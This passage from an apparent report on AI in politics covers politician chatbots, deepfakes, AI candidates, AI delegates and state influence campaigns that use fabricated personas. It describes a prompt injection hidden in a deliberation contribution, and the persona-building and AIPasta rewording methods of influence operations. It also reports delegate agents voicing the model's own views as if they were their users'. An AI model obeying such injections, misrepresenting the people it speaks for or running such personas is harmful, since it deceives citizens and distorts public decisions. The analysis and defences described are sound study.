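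The copy was still offline on 21 September, when *Error 404* (Kamarulzaman and Morden, 2026) reported that Zetrix had declined to comment on its terms with PKR. Party leaders and the Prime Minister's Office did not reply to inquiries. Zetrix is a large government contractor that provides online services linked to the road transport and immigration departments. Sum Dek Joe, policy spokesperson for the party Bersama, saw nothing inherently wrong with the company building a chatbot for PKR, but said that doing so without disclosing the cost or who pays "tends to blur the line between the public office and the political party".

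Mark Sewards's copy in Britain had tighter limits, so it would not comment on Donald Trump or Keir Starmer. This frustrates a constituent who wants to know what her MP thinks of his own party leader, and a letter to his office might well get her further. But the limits spare Sewards from having to disown an opinion he never expressed. Makers of these copies face a trade-off, because a wrong answer often does the most damage on the questions where a politician's personal view is most interesting.

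### Erion Veliaj's messages from detention

Erion Veliaj, the mayor of Tirana, has been detained since February 2025 on charges of corruption, money laundering and concealing assets, which he denies. The city council dismissed him that September on Prime Minister Edi Rama's initiative. But by November he looked likely to keep his powers until the 2027 local elections, even though he could not perform his duties from prison, according to BB.LV's *The Mayor of Albania's Capital is in Prison but Issues Orders* (2025).

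In October 2026 Veliaj posted a video in which an AI avatar of him promised free school meals, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Tirana mayor Erion Veliaj uses AI avatar to address voters from jail*. The avatar stood in front of the Albanian and municipal flags and called his custody "hostage-taking". Instagram labelled the video as AI content, according to IBTimes UK's *Albanian Mayor Leads From Prison With Help From an AI Avatar* (2026). Another AI video appeared on Facebook in November, and Cani (2026) mocked it in *Veliaj si "Diella" i thur lavde vetes nga qelia* by comparing Veliaj to Diella.

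Unlike PMX AI, the avatar delivered a fixed message, so Veliaj could have approved every word, but viewers cannot tell from the video whether he did. 24 Orë's *Politico e krahason Veliajn me Imran Khan dhe Bolsonaron* (2026) relayed Politico's comparison of Veliaj with other jailed politicians, including Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan. In December 2023, Khan's party played a speech in a clone of his voice and said it had written the script from notes he passed to his lawyers. A prisoner's words could change as they pass through so many people, and he is poorly placed to notice.

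There is a good argument for allowing such videos. Veliaj is an elected mayor who had not been convicted when he posted the first one, and few people would object to a written statement from his cell. But the flags and the pledge make him look like a mayor at work, even though parents cannot ask him at a public meeting who will pay for the meals or when they will start.

### How faithful a copy can be

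Researchers can test a copy's fidelity most easily when the politician's real decision is on record. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had language models play 710 members of the European Parliament and predict their votes on 47 important proposals in 2024. They compared the predictions with the members' 27,770 individual decisions.

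For each prediction, the model received the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group (the cross-border alliance to which the party belongs). It also received the speeches each group's representative gave before the vote, in random order and with the names of politicians and parties removed. In the most successful version, the model reasoned in writing before choosing to vote for, vote against or abstain. The researchers tested two Llama and two Qwen models. They chose Llama because its training data reportedly ended before the first vote, so the data was unlikely to include the results.

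The best model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, achieved a weighted F1 score of 0.793, which does not mean that 79.3% of its predictions were right. For each of the three options, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it predicts that option) with recall (how many of the real cases it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The weighted score averages the F1 scores for the three options, giving more weight to the more common ones. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so a program that always predicts "for" has a precision of 0.77, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.87 on that option. It scores zero on the other two, which brings its weighted score down to 0.666. The model did clearly better than this program, but the program is right about 77% of the time without using any information about the politician.

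The model almost never predicted an abstention, although members abstained in about 6% of cases. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that abstaining is often strategic. A member whose national party and European group disagree may abstain to avoid offending either. The party controls whether she can stand again and the group affects her influence in parliament, but a model imitating her has no career at stake.

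The model was also most accurate for centre-left, liberal and green members and least accurate for groups at either edge of the political spectrum. When it wasn't assigned a politician, it voted for 43 of the 47 proposals. The researchers then replaced the real speeches with generated ones that argued the opposite side. Simulated centrists mostly kept their votes, while simulated members of the far left and far right changed theirs much more often. This suggests that a copy of a radical politician would be easier to talk out of her positions than a copy of a moderate one, which is worrying in a system that anyone can argue with.

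In tests with a smaller Llama model, most of the improvement from adding detail to a member's name came from the party label. The name alone produced a score of 0.681, the name and national party 0.722, and the full description 0.728. Relying on party is a sensible way to predict votes, because real members usually follow their national party. The result is less reassuring about copies, because a constituent can look up the party line without one, and she has most reason to ask her own representative when that representative might depart from it.

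These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. PMX AI also had far more material about Anwar than the models had about each member. More material does not always help, though, and the two larger models did slightly worse when given a summary of the member's Wikipedia article instead of the short list of attributes. But Kreutner and colleagues cite work in which models given long interviews with ordinary people reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. A copy built from such interviews with a politician might be more faithful than one built from speeches.

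Constituents would struggle to notice when a copy misstated a member's position, and a copy's popularity with users is poor evidence of its accuracy. The models sometimes wrote plausible reasoning, based on real details of a member's life, for a position the member had not taken. Kreutner and colleagues also cite research by Herbold and others in which people often judged imitations of public figures more authentic than the figures' own answers.

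### What an error rate means in practice

No published error rate exists for PMX AI or Sewards's copy, so the numbers here are invented. If an MP's copy answered 10,000 questions a year and misstated her position in only 2% of them, 200 people could end up believing something false about their MP, based on what looks like her own word. An aide who read 100 randomly chosen transcripts would expect to find only about two of the mistakes.

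Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across subjects. Suppose 9,000 of the questions concern settled party policy, and the copy gets 1% of them wrong, or 90. The other 1,000 concern subjects on which the MP disagrees with her party, and the copy gets 30% of those wrong, or 300. The overall error rate is only 3.9%, but more than three-quarters of the mistakes concern the issues on which her own judgement matters most.

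If a copy is wrong about the MP's view on a hospital closure, it may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. A tired caseworker may well be wrong more than 2% of the time, but caseworkers can ask the MP when they are unsure, and different caseworkers tend to make different mistakes. The copy's makers could reduce the damage by logging every answer on subjects where she has no recorded position and having a person review those answers first.

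### Forged likenesses

Forgers can collect recordings of a politician's voice without the politician's cooperation. Most politicians have hours of audio online, and the software described in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* by Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) can imitate a new voice from a few seconds of audio.

The best-known early case is a fake video of Zelensky from 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion. It showed him telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers put it on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24, and it spread on social media. The head did not sit properly on the body and the voice sounded wrong. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear. Zelensky answered with a video of his own on the day the fake appeared. There were no reports of soldiers surrendering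 because of it.

The clearest evidence of an effect concerns trust in other videos. In 2023, John Twomey and colleagues published an analysis in *PLOS ONE* of tweets about deepfakes in the war in Ukraine, and found that some users dismissed genuine footage as fake. Tweets show only what some users wrote, so the study cannot establish how many Ukrainians changed their minds.

In mid-June 2025, someone impersonating Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov" and privately contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left at least two of them voicemails in an AI imitation of Rubio's voice. In a cable dated 3 July, which journalists reported a few days later, the State Department warned its diplomats and said the impostor was probably trying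 to gain access to information or accounts. Officials told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

Zelensky could respond to the forgery of him because it was public, but Rubio could not correct a voicemail he did not know about. He depended on a recipient becoming suspicious and checking with his department. A foreign minister who acted on the message might have learned of the mistake only after sending confidential information.

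In the campaign for the 2026 US midterm elections, politicians' declared opponents made several forged likenesses of them. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, posted an AI-generated video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer grinning and repeating the line "every day gets better for us". The video carried a small AI label. Schumer had said these words about the shutdown to a news outlet that printed them, but no footage of him saying them existed.

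The following month the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Georgia, went further with a deepfake in which his Democratic opponent, Senator Jon Ossoff, appeared to say that he had voted to keep the government closed and had only ever seen a farm on Instagram. Ossoff had voted against Republican funding bills, but the campaign invented the remark about farms. In March 2026 the Republican committee posted a video in which a realistic imitation of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, read out his old social media posts and added invented comments approving of them.

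A party committee or campaign posted each of these videos under its own name, and reporters quickly pointed out that they were synthetic. Voters therefore know who is responsible, but they may still misremember the candidate's manner or remember him saying things he never said. The effect of these videos on votes is unknown. View counts would not measure it, because they include people who already supported the maker, people who were following the controversy and people who recognised the forgery.

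The Schumer video is the hardest of the three to judge. The committee chose the expression and tone of voice, which can change the meaning of a sentence as much as changing a word can. The video's defenders can say that the quotation was real and that campaigns have long printed opponents' words beside unflattering photographs, but a reader of a printed quotation knows that she is not watching the politician say it.

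### Whether the politician's consent is enough

Consent separates Anwar's copy from the synthetic Ossoff. A politician who approves a copy can set its limits, correct it and switch it off, and voters can blame him for what it tells them. On this view, a copy resembles a speechwriter, who also works without constituents' approval.

The comparison works for Veliaj's avatar if he approved the script. It works less well for PMX AI, because a politician reads a speech before adopting it, and Anwar could not have read the answer about Sabah before Chin did. Anwar had agreed to be imitated, but that did not mean he agreed that instalments deserved serious consideration. Malaysians could hold him responsible for releasing the copy, but they could not rely on the answer to predict what he would do.

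Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them "his judgment" as well as his industry. Such judgement includes hearing an argument and perhaps changing one's mind. The copy appeared to do this when Chin made his case for instalments, but Anwar had heard nothing and his view of Sabah had not changed. A delegate, who does what constituents ask, would also have missed the request.

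Requiring politicians to give constituents their personal attention every time would be too demanding. MPs have never answered every letter themselves, and someone who wants to know how her MP voted last week loses nothing by getting a correct answer from software. A copy that reports positions the politician has already taken needs only his consent and someone to check and correct its answers. When a constituent asks for a new commitment or tries to change the politician's mind, the copy should tell her that he has not decided and pass her message to someone who can show it to him.

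## AI election candidates and whether a machine can represent anyone

PMX AI spoke for Malaysia's sitting prime minister, whereas the backers of an AI candidate want voters to put a system in charge. Where they have tried this, officials have recognised only people as office-holders. Usually, therefore, a human registers as the candidate, would hold the seat, and promises to vote or govern as the system directs. Victor Miller, who works for the public library in Cheyenne, Wyoming, calls this human a "meat avatar".

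The idea of an AI candidate is older than ChatGPT. In Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), the philosopher Ted Lechterman recalls that a chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2017, and that another, named Sam, ran for office in New Zealand. Three later campaigns reached a vote count.

| | AI Steve | VIC | Gaitana IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | UK Parliament, Brighton Pavilion, July 2024 | Mayor of Cheyenne, primary, August 2024 | Indigenous seats in Colombia's Congress, March 2026 |
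| Name on the ballot | AI Steve | Victor Miller | Gaitana IA |
| Who would have held office | Steve Endacott | Victor Miller | Carlos Redondo Rincón (Senate) and Luz Rincón (House) |
| What would have guided their votes | Policies developed with residents | The chatbot's decisions | Proposals with at least 100 approvals |
| Votes | 179 | 327 of 11,036 | Under 3,000 |

### How the three systems were supposed to work

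AI Steve talked with Brighton residents about subjects from housing to bin collection, offered policy ideas and asked for suggestions, according to *No hallucination* (2024), a Reuters report published by Rappler. Endacott planned to have local volunteers he called validators score the resulting proposals before he adopted them. Britain's Electoral Commission confirmed that Endacott himself would be the member of parliament if AI Steve won.

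VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) was a chatbot that Miller built on OpenAI's GPT-4. He promised that VIC would make the decisions and he would carry them out. Residents might influence VIC by what they told it, but Miller's pledge did not require it to follow the majority. When Thier (2024), in *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*, asked about VIC's politics, Miller called it a mainstream OpenAI model that was "pretty pragmatic and centrist" and probably leaned a little left. This was a guess about a commercial product's default opinions, and Cheyenne's voters had no better description of how their mayor would make decisions.

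Gaitana IA's makers disliked the label "AI candidate". Natalia Aase, a co-founder, told Latin America Reports (*Gaitana IA*, 2026) that humans led the project and that the software was a consensus tool. She said people aged 14 to 25 from a Senú Indigenous community in Coveñas had developed it. They modelled it on the community's custom of discussing subjects such as fishing or women's health around tables. Colombians could sign up through a link and propose debates, and the software organised what they wrote. Once a proposal reached consensus, the people holding the seats would "decide the direction of the proposed laws". The Registraduría, which validates candidates in Colombia, let Gaitana onto the ballot.

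Aase said the system would prevent corruption because at least 100 people had to approve a decision, and nobody could manipulate them without knowing who they were. But this anonymity also makes it hard to show that the approvals came from 100 different people. The project stored its records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is difficult to alter afterwards, but this does not stop fake approvals from being recorded in the first place. A threshold of 100 is also low for a national seat, and by itself it takes no account of how many people object.

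### The "qualified elector" rule

Wyoming officials at first disagreed about VIC less than the headlines suggested. On 10 June 2024 the secretary of state, Chuck Gray, urged Cheyenne's city clerk to reject the application. Straight Arrow News' *AI-assisted mayoral candidate in Wyoming sparks legal questions* reported his argument that only a "qualified elector", meaning a real person, can run for office, and that candidates must be registered voters. The clerk, Kristina Jones, did not dispute that a bot cannot run. According to *Wyoming Voters Deserve Better Than The Circus In Cheyenne* (Lange, 2024), a column critical of the campaign, she replied that the real candidate was Miller, who was eligible.

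An elector is someone entitled to vote. Open Primaries Education Fund's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum In Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), from an unrelated case, notes that Wyoming's constitution uses the word both for voters and for people qualified to stand for office. Software has no citizenship, age or home address, so it does not qualify as an elector, regardless of how well it would govern. The result resembles the Albanian court's finding that Diella is not an official.

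The county still had to decide which name to print on the ballot. Wyoming law allows a candidate to appear under the name by which he is generally known. Debra Lee, the county clerk, decided that Miller was not generally known as VIC because, according to Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024), he had insisted in many interviews that he and VIC were separate. In Cowboy State Daily's *AI Candidate Can Run For Cheyenne Mayor, But Won’t Be On Ballot* (2024), Miller called the decision "lukewarm", since the county had neither thrown him off the ballot nor approved what he asked for.

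Nobody stopped Miller from promising to obey VIC. The rule determines who may hold an office but doesn't restrict whose advice the holder takes, and he has relied on that gap ever since.

### Miller's attempt to run for the US Senate

In May 2026 Miller announced that he and his nephew Landon would run as meat avatars, Miller for the US Senate as a Republican and Landon for Cheyenne's city council. Miller filed only as "Victor", while Landon used his full name. Y95 Country's *Cheyenne Man Blocked From Running as AI U.S. Senate Candidate* (2026) reported that Landon was on the city clerk's list of nine candidates for his ward.

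Gray's office rejected that application. It asked Miller to submit another that complied with the rules on ballot names and to confirm that he was a qualified elector "rather than an AI bot", according to *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (Wyoming Secretary of State, 2026). Miller never did. He sued on 28 May, in a case that *Wyoming Republican U.S. Senate Candidate Files Federal Lawsuit* (Winger, 2026) identifies as Miller v. Gray. The next day, Judge Alan B. Johnson denied a temporary restraining order, finding that Miller was unlikely to win and had not suffered irreparable harm.

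Miller then amended his complaint to list 11 claims under the federal and state constitutions, which McFarland (2026) summarises in *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot*. Miller argued that people knew him as "Victor", that no other Senate candidate had that name, and that reporters had printed his surname only because their style rules required it. He said that forcing him to add his surname was compelled speech. He also complained that the state had asked no other candidate that year to confirm in writing that they were a person.

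The office had an obvious reason to single Miller out, because he had been telling the press that a bot would occupy the seat. He could also have satisfied the demand in one sentence. Both facts weaken the complaint about unequal treatment, though it sounds stronger than the one about the surname.

The Republican primary took place without him on 18 August. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Natrona County Official Precinct-by-Precinct Summary* (2026) lists five candidates for the Senate nomination, none named Miller or Victor. A federal judge has since dismissed his case, as Beck reported on 16 October in *Judge denies Wyoming AI candidate* (2026).

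Miller had told Wyoming Public Media that the meat avatar system was "bulletproof" (*Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate*, 2026). His own candidacy failed, but Landon got onto the candidate list with the same pledge. Gray says he won't let AI take advantage of the electoral system. But in Miller's case, Gray's office enforced a rule about names and a request for confirmation, and a candidate who fills in the form normally can still promise to take orders from software.

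### Public support

David Karpf, a media scholar at George Washington University, told CNN that AI candidacies were a gimmick and that he saw no need to legislate because he expected nobody to vote for a chatbot. The Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics includes his comments in *Mayor AI?*. The results have mostly supported his prediction. VIC came fourth of six with 3% of the vote, Gaitana won less than 2% of the votes for the Indigenous seat, and AI Steve did worse than either.

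A 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, where Lechterman works, pointed the other way. It asked people in several countries about replacing politicians with AI, and a majority of Europeans wanted to replace at least some of them. Chinese respondents were keener on AI making public policy, and Americans were more wary. The survey predates ChatGPT, so most respondents had to imagine the AI they were judging. Their answers are better evidence of impatience with politicians in 2021 than of what people want from AI now.

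The survey and the election results are compatible. Someone can like the idea of fewer human politicians and still refuse to let a chatbot set up by a library employee run their town. Candidates without major-party backing also tend to do badly with or without AI, so AI Steve's low vote is only weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

### The case for machine representatives

The best argument for an AI representative is that it could talk to far more of its constituents than a human can. An MP with 70,000 constituents would need almost three years of 40-hour weeks to speak to each of them for five minutes. In practice, she hears from the small minority who write or turn up, and they are unlikely to be typical. An AI system could hold all 70,000 conversations, at any hour, and ask again when a bill changed.

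An AI representative would also have no career to protect. Lechterman points out that chatbots are not easily tempted by money, power or glory. Rama made a similar claim about Diella, but the argument is more persuasive in a legislature, where a member's hope of promotion or a later job in industry can influence a vote without anyone breaking the law.

Continuous consultation could also give voters more freedom to choose policies individually, whereas elections make them choose between packages. A Brazilian in 2022 could vote for Lula or Bolsonaro, but not for Lula's health policy and Bolsonaro's tax policy. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), treats these packages as a way of sparing voters effort, since few people have time to judge every proposal. If software can do that work, there is much less reason to bundle policies together.

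Miller made a more personal case. He told Thier about a long struggle to get public records from the state, and said that human politicians, himself included, were part of the problem. People who have waited months for a reply from a government office may find a tireless machine attractive even if they know it makes mistakes.

### Objections and replies

An AI system has nothing to lose, so nobody can punish it. Voters can remove a politician, and that prospect may keep her honest. A defender of AI candidates can reply that punishment is a remedy for self-interest, and that a system without self-interest needs only correction or replacement. This is a fair point about motives, but someone still has to decide that the system has failed, and someone must have the access to correct it. If only the operator has that access, constituents have to persuade the operator, whom they may have no way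 to remove.

A machine also has no stake in the outcome, whereas an MP who votes to close a hospital may need that hospital one day. Defenders can answer that plenty of politicians are rich enough to go elsewhere, and that we want judges to have no stake in their cases. Having no stake also makes the machine look incorruptible, but its backers cannot count it only as an advantage. The lack of a stake does little harm when the task is to report what constituents want, but it matters much more when a representative has to decide how much sacrifice to ask of them, because people accept sacrifices more readily from someone who shares them.

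Lechterman adds that besides answering questions, politicians supervise staff, negotiate with colleagues and take responsibility for their choices. A Brighton accountant similarly told Reuters that an MP has to speak up for constituents in parliament. Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, argue that language models lack an internal sense of civic role. They looked for directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to particular concepts, and measured how far ordinary scenarios pushed the models along them. In one model, honesty scored 0.707 and civic role −0.047. However, the three models they tested were small and already old, and this kind of measurement reveals little about how a system would behave in office.

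The most serious objection is that whoever configures the system has power over its decisions. VIC depended on OpenAI, which cut off Miller's access in June 2024 because its terms did not allow political campaigning. Miller rebuilt the chatbot on the same service without permission and was still using it on election day. Had he won, a company in San Francisco could have switched off the chatbot making the mayor's decisions, or unintentionally changed those decisions through a routine update.

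Gudiño-Rosero replies that many firms supply language models, and that being able to switch between them reduces the risk of manipulation. This works for a person choosing her own software, but the residents of Cheyenne could not have switched the model Miller used.

The operator's power would also grow as more AI candidates won seats. Endacott told Reuters that he planned to recruit more of them across the country, and Miller, after losing his own election, announced an organisation to promote AI decision-making in public office. If fifty MPs took directions from one system, whoever edited its instructions could change how all fifty voted. Party leaders already direct more votes than that, but the public knows who they are, and party members or MPs can usually replace them.

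### Whether voters can hold the proxy to the promise

Defenders of AI candidates can best answer worries about accountability by pointing to the human proxy. If Miller had become mayor and signed an illegal contract on VIC's recommendation, prosecutors could have charged him, and voters could have voted him out at the next election. The British and Wyoming officials both insisted on this human accountability when they said who would hold the office.

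The more a proxy has to answer for his decisions, the harder it becomes to keep his promise to obey the AI. Suppose VIC's decision was to close a fire station, and Mayor Miller believed people would die as a result. If he obeyed, voters could punish him for a decision he thought was wrong, though he could reply that they had elected him to obey. If he refused, he would be doing what we expect of a responsible mayor, but he would also become an ordinary politician with a software adviser, which is not what his supporters voted for.

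The law would be little help to those supporters. Germany's constitution frees members of parliament from orders and instructions, and France's declares binding mandates void. British voters cannot recall an MP merely for breaking a promise. American voters cannot recall a senator at all, so Miller could have ignored VIC for six years if he had won a Senate seat.

That leaves the proxy's reputation, which constrains him only if voters can compare his votes with the system's directions, so he would have to publish each direction before he voted. Even then, he would control the question, and could reword it until he got the answer he wanted and publish only the last attempt. Language models can also favour an option because of its position, which is why Gudiño-Rosero presented every pair of policies in both orders.

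Someone else could run the system, with the wording and model version fixed in advance. This would make cheating much harder but give considerable power to whoever wrote the questions. Gaitana's arrangement was more honest because its candidates kept some discretion over what happened to a proposal. That discretion would have made it easier for voters to hold them responsible for what they did, though harder to catch them breaking a promise.

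### AI delegates for individual citizens

The physicist César Hidalgo proposes replacing shared representatives with personal AI agents. Each citizen's agent would know her preferences, negotiate with the other agents and write legislation with them. This removes some of the difficulty with proxies, since a citizen can change an agent she dislikes. Lechterman doubts that it removes representation, because the experts who design the algorithms would become the real kingmakers, and voting on those experts would probably be the only legitimate way to authorise their power.

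The proposal also depends on whether an agent can predict what its citizen wants. Gudiño-Rosero tested this with data from Brazucracia, a website where volunteers chose between two policies at a time during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, and 267 participants made 8,719 choices. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on data from half of the participants, including each person's age, sex, education, location, political leaning and choices. The models then predicted the choices of the other half.

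The best model, a version of Llama 2, was right 76.68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other models with figures in the thesis's main comparison scored around 70%. Gudiño-Rosero also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always pick Lula's policies and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also predicted choices between two policies from the same programme, which the bundle rule cannot do, with 65% to 77% accuracy.

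This is a better result for AI delegates than the European Parliament simulation, where most of the improvement over a name alone came from the party label. But a delegate with the best model's accuracy would still make the wrong choice almost a quarter of the time. Because these models had only a demographic profile of each person, they would tend to mispredict people whose views differ from those of their demographic group. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists. They were also more accurate for graduates than for others, so graduates would get more of what they wanted if such delegates voted.

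The models did better at estimating what the whole group wanted. For each policy, the thesis calculates a win rate:

win rate = times participants chose the policy / times it appeared in a pair they judged

It then measures how closely the win rates from a small sample match those of all 267 participants, using R², which reaches 100% when one set of rates predicts the other perfectly. A random 5% of participants, or about 13 people, gave an R² of roughly 30%. Adding a model's predictions for some of the remaining participants raised it to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. Mistakes about individuals can cancel out in a total, so the method looks more promising for improving polls cheaply than for representing any one citizen. The models are old, and newer ones with access to a person's past choices would probably make fewer mistakes.

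### What happened when people used delegates

Habermolt, a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), uses AI agents as delegates. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open debates, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. It can also draft a statement for the whole group to adopt, and it ranks other agents' statements. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them.

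By May 2026 the site's 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 debates. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649 on a scale where texts with nearly the same content score close to 1. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer user profiles did not make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the language model's own view of a topic instead of the user's.

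Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain, and people who agree to an interview may already hold more unusual views. These limitations are less likely to explain the identical openings. If the 54 people had written for themselves, two-thirds of their contributions would not have started with the same four words.

Only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been content with what their agents wrote. But the system is designed for people who are absent, and many of them may not have known which debates their agents had joined. Correcting a profile affects only future opinions, so a user with an active agent may have to find many old mistakes one by one.

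Language models acting as judges found that the site's method produced statements that suited the agents better than those from nine alternative methods. But they rated these winning statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them, because wording that suits everyone tends to be vague. No one asked the users whether they agreed with the statements.

Low and colleagues warn that agents could distort a collective decision while creating "the appearance of broad participation". This hollowing out would be unusual because every delegate would act for a real person who had consented. That person would have given a general authorisation once, and the opinions the delegate then expressed may come more from the model than from her.

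Political parties could have delegates too. Gudiño-Rosero built agents for individual Swiss lawmakers from their legislative records and had agents from the same party deliberate, to test whether the results would cover a wider range of the party's views than its official communications do. Such agents could help voters see how divided a party is. They would be less suitable for making commitments, because parties often settle their divisions through bargains that do not appear in the record.

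Delegates that read one another's text are also open to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the software in an ordinary contribution. A participant in a housing debate might add a line telling the system to disregard opponents of new building and report that everyone agrees. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks using opinions from a 2023 deliberative experiment in Britain, varying the rhetoric and the balance of opinion, and found that reasoning makes the models that write consensus statements more robust. The thesis also presents a defence that screens for injected instructions and converts opinions into a structured form before the model combines them. Attacks can still succeed against more robust models, and an attacker needs to succeed only on the vote that matters to them. People at a public meeting would notice such an instruction, but citizens who have sent delegates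 would have to find it in a transcript afterwards.

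## Fabricated people in covert state influence campaigns

In covert influence campaigns, states or their contractors use fabricated personas, invented people presented as real, so that a government's message seems to come from someone with no connection to it. The persona may be a voter, a journalist or the head of a research centre. Unlike an AI delegate that a citizen has agreed to send into a debate, a fabricated persona does not represent a real citizen.

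States used fabricated people in covert influence campaigns before generative AI. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet and had links to the Internet Research Agency, which had tried to influence the 2016 American election. AI first drew attention in such campaigns through computer-generated newsreaders. In late 2022, the research firm Graphika found pro-China accounts posting videos of them presenting bulletins for Wolf News, a fictitious outlet. The videos attracted very few views. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites work suggesting that Venezuela may use AI newscasters for disinformation. The avatars that protect Venezuelan reporters serve a very different purpose. Most personas in recent campaigns never appear on video, because editors and officials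 usually judge strangers by their writing.

### How a campaign is put together

Campaign operators first invent the people, and a language model can write a name, biography and opinions for each one in seconds. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) notes that current models produce persuasive posts in dozens of languages at little cost. Each persona still needs an account, and platforms try to limit how many accounts one person can open.

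The personas then need a past, because people distrust new accounts. AI can write a life story, but it cannot change when an account was created. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, an investigation for the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) studied a network of fake Iranians on X whose accounts were all created in 2023. The network published about 99.5% of its posts from January 2025 onwards, so somebody had set up the accounts well before using them much.

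Placing the material where people will see it is harder to automate. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, argued in 2024 that AI helps with volume and translation but not with distribution, which is the main problem, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. An editor has to accept an article, or somebody has to pay for it to appear. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a likely Chinese actor that got articles written with ChatGPT onto news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador. One article was labeled "sponsored".

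Fabricated personas have to seem to agree without sounding like copies of each other. Older campaigns often pasted the same text into many accounts, which a suspicious reader could discover with one search. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, describes a newer method called AIPasta, in which AI rewords a message so that each version looks independently written. Rewording takes little effort, but the operators still need enough accounts to post all the versions.

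### A research centre and seven journalists

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America, which the company named Dark Clark, and an Iranian one that it named Bogus Bylines. OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind both.

The Russian operatives set up a Social Research Center that presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They appear to have controlled it through an invented woman named Mia Clark, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The centre's local staff were real. They seem not to have known that they were working for Russians, and much of what the centre published was their own original research, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence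 ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). An expert who gave one of them an interview would have met a sincere person with a real name and job, whose employer was a front.

The operatives also impersonated a regional education authority in Peru. By their own account, they tricked some schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Ukrainians admire and many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and a fact-checker would have been able to confirm it. A Polish news report on the event prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning professed Bandera supporters from entering Poland.

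OpenAI put this operation in Category 5 of the six-category Breakout Scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. The scale, published by Brookings, ranks operations by how far their material spreads beyond the accounts that first post it. But much of the evidence comes from reports that the operatives wrote for their superiors with ChatGPT's help, and NPR notes that they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. The school event and the politician's response have support outside those reports, but the number of schools the operatives tricked is less certain.

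The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitches to editors, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. That is roughly one article per journalist per month, a normal pace for a freelancer. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. Another posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without prior review, so only some of the articles are evidence that an editor was fooled.

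One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but a follower count does not measure how many people read a given article. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which received few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI thought that both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thought AI made more of a difference in the Iranian case. He told NPR that it helped the operators write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years earlier. The two views are compatible, because campaigns invented journalists before AI, but a team that writes poor English would have struggled to keep getting articles published under seven invented names.

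### Borrowed experts and fake voters

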